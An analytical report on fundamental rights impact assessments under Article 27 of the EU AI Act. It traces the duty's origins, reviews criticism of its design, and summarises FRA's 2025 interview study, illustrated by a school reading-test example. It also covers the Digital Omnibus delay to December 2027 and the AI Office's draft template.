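The clearest documented link between FRA's work and the AI Act is a footnote in which the Commission cited FRA's 2020 report when listing those who had recommended a FRIA. The citation shows that the Commission knew of the proposal and took it seriously enough to give a reason for rejecting it, but not that FRA persuaded anyone to adopt it.

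The wording of Parliament's Article 29a suggests that the campaign groups were a more likely source than FRA. In 2022, EDRi and its partners asked for an assessment of the "geographic and temporal scope" of use, and Article 29a contained the same phrase. They also wanted the assessment to cover any "specific risk of harm likely to impact marginalised persons", which is close to Parliament's "specific risks of harm likely to impact marginalised persons or vulnerable groups". Both texts also covered harm to the environment, which FRA's opinion did not mention. Article 27 of the final Act keeps the words "specific risks of harm likely to" but no longer mentions marginalised persons.

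Such close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, though both texts could have drawn on a common source. FRA's opinion has no comparable wording. FRA's findings may still have convinced members of Parliament that a duty was needed, and the campaign groups may then have supplied the language. FRA's staff may also have made the case to lawmakers in person, which a comparison of texts would not reveal.

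FRA was also one of many bodies calling for assessments. In its 2020 report, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights itself credited international organisations, academics and civil society with earlier calls. Its examples included:

- the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group (2019), which recommended a FRIA before development wherever a system might harm fundamental rights;
- a recommendation by the Council of Europe (2020), the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong, which wanted assessments before public procurement, during development and throughout use;
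- Canada's mandatory assessment for federal agencies, a questionnaire of more than 50 questions that produces a published impact score.

Not all of these sources are independent of FRA, which belonged to the expert group. The method is older than the debate about AI. Lasek-Markey and Hogan trace human rights impact assessments to the 1990s, and the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights made them better known. Mantelero proposed a version for AI in 2018, the same year FRA first recommended assessments focused on fundamental rights.

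FRA did not invent the idea of fundamental rights impact assessments, and the evidence that it shaped the text of Article 27 is weak. Its more distinctive contribution was to test the assumption behind the Commission's refusal by interviewing organisations about what they had actually assessed. Mantelero and AWO later defended the duty against the same assumption. Their agreement with FRA strengthens the argument but is not evidence that FRA influenced the lawmakers.

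### Criticism of the design

Scholars and campaigners mostly support the duty but find Article 27 too weak. Mantelero objects that the Act requires providers to consider fundamental rights for all high-risk systems but requires this of only some deployers, although deployers know the setting best.

Another criticism concerns the questionnaire. Mantelero accepts that a template can help but argues that the assessment needs expert judgement, because the same camera system raises different issues in a school and at a national border. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, written for a Spanish consumer federation, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) fear a "tick box culture". Under Article 27 the deployer assesses itself, and no outsider has to take part. Russo Botero and Scott want affected groups and independent experts to join the assessment, in discussions that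 can end in a decision not to use the system. They acknowledge that this participation would need extra funding.

Lasek-Markey and Hogan worry about people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. An office could compare error rates for women and men, and then for migrants and non-migrants, and still miss an error that mainly affects migrant women. Article 27 requires deployers to identify affected groups but does not specifically require them to look at such combinations.

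They also point out that the Act sets no explicit penalty for breaching Article 27. This weakness may not be permanent, because the Act leaves member states to set penalties for infringements in general, so national law could penalise a failure to carry out an assessment.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* offers a more optimistic reading. It argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public authorities, which may assess more than the Act requires or decide not to use a system at all. The Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that a compliant system can be sold throughout the EU, but that does not oblige a city to buy it. The article compares a city's refusal to "selling arrangements", a term from EU case law for national rules on how goods are sold, which are usually outside the rules on free movement. On this view, a provider could not use EU market law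 or its own fundamental rights to challenge the refusal.

The argument is persuasive for a decision not to buy, though the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say if a provider sued. It also answers part of the complaint about scope, since a public hospital could assess its AI medical devices voluntarily. It helps less when the authority does not want to look further, and it does not extend the duty to the supermarket chain.

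## Putting the duty into practice, 2025 and 2026

Under the AI Act as adopted, deployers were due to start doing FRIAs in August 2026. In the meantime, FRA looked into how ready they were. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, which FRA published in December 2025, draws on interviews with 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Twelve were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies, and the other 26 worked for organisations that developed the systems, used them or did both. FRA also asked 18 members of the public for their views.

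The imprint names no individual authors, so the findings are FRA's, though Reichel used some of the interview material in his March 2026 talk in Vienna.

### What the organisations were doing

None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way, though some had informal habits. A company that made recruitment software held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. One of an asylum authority's "unspoken premises" was that its search tool did not compromise the right to asylum. An employer had measured its system's bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but changed no process or policy. One provider had not written internal guidelines because too few customers asked about fundamental rights.

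Interviewees also missed the rights closest to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. This is partly a matter of vocabulary, since several people in education did worry that software could misjudge a child's reading, which an assessment would treat as a harm under the right to education. But someone who sees only a technical error may not ask what the school does with the result.

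FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in 2020, when few interviewees thought their own system could discriminate. All five providers and deployers in education acknowledged the risk of bias, and five of the eight in public benefits raised it without prompting. FRA calls this a positive trend. However, only the Netherlands and Spain were in both studies, and education, asylum and recruitment were not among the main fields in 2020, so the difference may come from who was interviewed.

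The sample is small, and FRA says it is not representative. The finding about the right to education rests on six interviews, and only three of the people interviewed about law enforcement worked for a provider or deployer. FRA had trouble finding participants and suspected that legal uncertainty made organisations less open. The interviews also ended in early 2025, well before Article 27 applied, so the lack of structured assessments did not breach it. The study can't show what these organisations would do once the law obliged them, only how much they still had to do when they were interviewed.

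FRA also found a problem that arises before any assessment. Some interviewees thought their system fell under the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it qualified. FRA gives the example of software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help determine where they come from. A provider could call that preparatory, but if the software misjudges a dialect and nobody corrects the error, the authority may conclude that the applicant lied. FRA wants the Commission to read the exception narrowly and to delete parts of it if providers apply it too broadly.

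### Four steps, applied to a reading test

The report sets out four steps as a minimum for any assessment. In an invented case that illustrates them, a public school authority uses software that listens to 10,000 pupils read aloud and flags those who seem to need remedial teaching. The software wrongly flags 320 of the 8,000 native speakers of the school's language (4%) and 240 of the 2,000 other pupils (12%).

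In step 1, the authority records what the software is for, how it works, which data the provider used to build it, how many children it will test and what teachers will do with the results. It might learn that the provider trained the software mostly on recordings of native speakers.

**The second step is to identify the people affected.** Pupils who speak another language at home are an obvious group. Children who stutter are another, and so are native speakers with a strong regional dialect, whom a parent in Sweden mentioned to FRA.

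**The third step is to assess the effect on each right and prevent or reduce the harm.** FRA wants every assessment to cover privacy and data protection, equality, and the right to an effective remedy, as well as any other right relevant to the setting.

For privacy, the authority asks whether it needs to keep the recordings at all. For equality, it compares the error rates. Pupils who are not native speakers are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those who are. An official who only read parents' complaints might miss this, because native speakers are the larger group and make up 320 of the 560 wrongly flagged pupils. The authority should also count the pupils in each group who need help but are missed by the software.

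The authority could then ask the provider for better texts. A deployer in FRA's study did this because children who spoke another language at home might not know certain words or references. The authority could also have a teacher retest every flagged child. Suppose the teachers catch three quarters of the mistakes in both groups. That leaves 80 native speakers (1%) and 60 others (3%) wrongly flagged. Far fewer children are harmed, but those in the second group are still three times as likely to be harmed, so the authority has to do something about the software as well.

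The right to a remedy requires that parents know the school uses the software and how to challenge a result. One deployer told FRA about a letter assuring parents that the analyses were "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the outcomes. The effect on the right to education depends on what the school does after the software flags a child. Twenty minutes of extra reading practice a week does little harm to a child who didn't need it, but moving that child to a slower class for a year could do a lot.

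**In step 4, the authority makes a final judgement.** It asks whether it needs the software and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, compared with other ways of reaching the same goal. The obvious alternative is for teachers to listen to the children themselves. To compare the two, the authority has to know how often teachers misjudge pupils without the software, which it may never have measured.

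A check confined to data protection would cover whether the authority may make the recordings, who can hear them and when it deletes them. The authority could get all of this right and still send 560 children to remedial classes by mistake. A good DPIA would go further. Reichel's Vienna slides point to existing DPIA guidance that includes the question "Could this lead to discrimination?" But an authority that answered only by saying it treats all pupils alike would not discover the 12%.

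In those slides, effective remedy is a separate fifth block after the final judgement, while the 2025 report includes it among the rights in step 3. The questions are nearly the same in both, and either version works as long as the authority sets up the complaints procedure before the first test.

### Cost and overlapping rules

An interviewee in public benefits said that organisations like theirs were "somewhat drowning in all the well-meaning guidelines, regulations, and so on". The complaint is reasonable, because a welfare office may have to follow data protection law, discrimination law, the AI Act and the rules of its own field, and several of these require it to describe the same system.

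FRA argues that practical guidance would simplify matters more safely than changes to the law. Deployers can reuse what they already have, including the provider's information and a DPIA, and leave out rights that are irrelevant to the system. An expert who helps organisations with assessments described a method that has questions about 50 rights but starts with what the system does and where, so that the assessor can exclude many of them early. Some of this expert's clients ask for a lighter check of systems that the Act does not class as high-risk, so at least a few organisations think an assessment is worth paying for.

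FRA also argues that assessments lead to better products and fairer competition. A provider in education welcomed the Act as an opportunity for developers to "pull their socks up and do it properly". Several others expected similar benefits, but the rules did not yet apply. FRA goes too far when it concludes that "regulation does not hamper innovation, competition or business", because interviews like these can show that some companies welcome a rule but can't measure what it costs other companies.

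### When the police see no need

People in law enforcement disagreed about whether an assessment was necessary. The interviews covered two kinds of system. One estimates whether a complaint to the police is false, mostly when someone may have invented a theft to claim insurance. The other estimates risks such as violence or reoffending among prisoners. The only provider interviewed and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risk to fundamental rights.

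An expert who had helped develop the false-complaints system argued that the risks were very limited because officers are also biased when they judge complaints without it. That could be a good defence if someone had compared the two and found the software fairer. Another expert pointed out that the system analyses reports written by police officers, so it may inherit their bias. Experts also warned that it could disadvantage people who don't speak the language well, such as tourists and immigrants. A victim of a real theft could be suspected of fraud.

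According to one expert, the police force using the system had done no assessment because it believed the system processed no personal data. Another expert thought it did process personal data. Data protection law required no data protection impact assessment (DPIA) if the force was right, but may have required one if it was wrong. A duty to assess that doesn't depend on personal data would have avoided this question.

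### Human oversight and self-assessment

Many interviewees relied on human oversight to catch mistakes. One education provider saw no risk to fundamental rights because its system did not replace human judgement. FRA notes that people tend to trust a machine's output too much (automation bias), and that the reviewer may be biased too. It accepts oversight as one safeguard among several, if an organisation designs it well. In the school example, a teacher who hears the child read again without seeing the score is a much better check than one who clicks "confirm".

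A reviewer also needs to find out when a decision was wrong. One asylum authority used AI to find information in asylum interviews that might matter to the security services. The authority passed on its reports but never heard back, which an employee called "our black box". Without feedback, the staff can't learn from their mistakes, however carefully they review each report.

Organisations' self-assessments have the same weakness. The deployer of the prison system told FRA that two audits had found no bias in the variables it used, but an expert said the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. FRA did not examine the system, so its report does not show who was right. Both could be right if the audits tested each variable but nobody compared the scores of Roma and other prisoners. Either way, someone who read only the deployer's account would have had no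 reason to look further.

FRA concludes that self-assessment works only when combined with independent oversight by bodies that have enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights. It says that both these bodies and the organisations they oversee know too little about which systems are safe to use and which safeguards work. It therefore asks the EU and its member states to pay for testing, especially for bias. Even competent testers will not always agree, because the result can depend on the measure of bias they choose. A deployer of AI in employment said that its staff had picked a measure that was easy to explain, but that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories".

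### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, shortly before FRA published its report. In the report's foreword, FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, wrote that the changes should not jeopardise fundamental rights and that organisations should prepare for the high-risk rules regardless of any delay. Reichel's slides of 19 March 2026 still gave August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments to the proposal a week later, and on 16 June it approved the text agreed with the Council. The law was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' blog post *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

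The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties for Annex III systems, including the FRIA, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The recitals give two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. Applying the duties without them would have raised costs. This argument for delay is stronger for providers, who need the standards to build their systems, than for a school authority that wants to compare error rates. But deployers were also waiting for their official template.

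Some deployers will have much longer, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market or in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A school authority that introduces its reading test in November 2027 could wait almost three years before doing a FRIA, and a private bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system has no final deadline. The exception now also covers systems introduced during the 16-month delay.

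The Omnibus also changes the link between the two assessments. Article 27(4) used to provide that a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations. Under the new version, the deployer may cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. Article 27(5) requires the official template to allow for this "where relevant". The six items required in a FRIA have not changed.

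The argument for the new wording is that describing the same system twice helps nobody. FRA had already argued in its 2025 report that deployers should be able to refer to their DPIA. ECNL, a civil society organisation, welcomes the result in its analysis *AI Omnibus* and notes that it had recommended cross-references. Some in industry had wanted to abolish the FRIA, and ECNL saw a risk during the negotiations that DPIAs would in effect replace it.

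In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi also welcomes the survival of the FRIA but fears that cross-references could become "a shortcut that narrows FRIAs to data protection risks". The law lets deployers refer to a DPIA only where it already meets an obligation, so the school authority could reuse the DPIA's description of the recordings but would still have to deal with the wrongly flagged pupils. EDRi's worry is still well founded in practice, because the organisations FRA interviewed knew data protection best, and a busy official can easily link to a DPIA without checking what it leaves out. Copying the relevant passages would be safer, since anyone reading the FRIA could then see the gaps. A cross-reference is of little use to a reader who doesn't have the DPIA, and ECNL points out that organisations do not publish DPIAs.

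Another change, a new Article 4a, lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test for bias. The 2024 Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The change addresses the municipal official's complaint to FRA in 2020 about data protection rules. Deployers may use sensitive data only if the testing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. They must protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. The article does not require deployers to test for bias, and an office that has never recorded ethnic origin still has no such data to use.

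The effect on outside oversight is mixed. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can still obtain documents about an AI system, but the amended Article 77 has them request the documents from the market surveillance authority. That authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or deployer. The bodies keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly. Where they have no such power, they now depend on how quickly the market surveillance authority works.

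### The AI Office's template

Many of the people FRA interviewed wanted a template or a checklist. In Vienna, Reichel quoted a German public official who asked for something "easy to implement" and not "halfway vague". A school official suggested an AI service that would interview the person doing the assessment and analyse the answers. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it listed the FRIA template among the guidance still in preparation.

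The AI Office published a draft of the FRIA template on 16 November 2026, with input from FRA, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. An accompanying notice explains who has to do a FRIA, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans an online tool for filling it in.

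The draft's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). That makes compliance simpler, but the article doesn't list necessity and proportionality, the subject of FRA's fourth step. If the final version doesn't include a question on them, the school authority could complete the form without asking whether teachers would do the job better.

The AI Office also looked for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and the call for volunteers closed on 4 December. In 2024, Utrecht University and a team of government IT specialists reported on a pilot in which public bodies used the Dutch assessment of fundamental rights and algorithms. FRA notes that some of these bodies lacked the expertise to carry it out. They already had a detailed template but needed people who could answer its questions. The AI Office's volunteers might run into the same problem. Several of FRA's interviewees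 in education asked for training for this reason.
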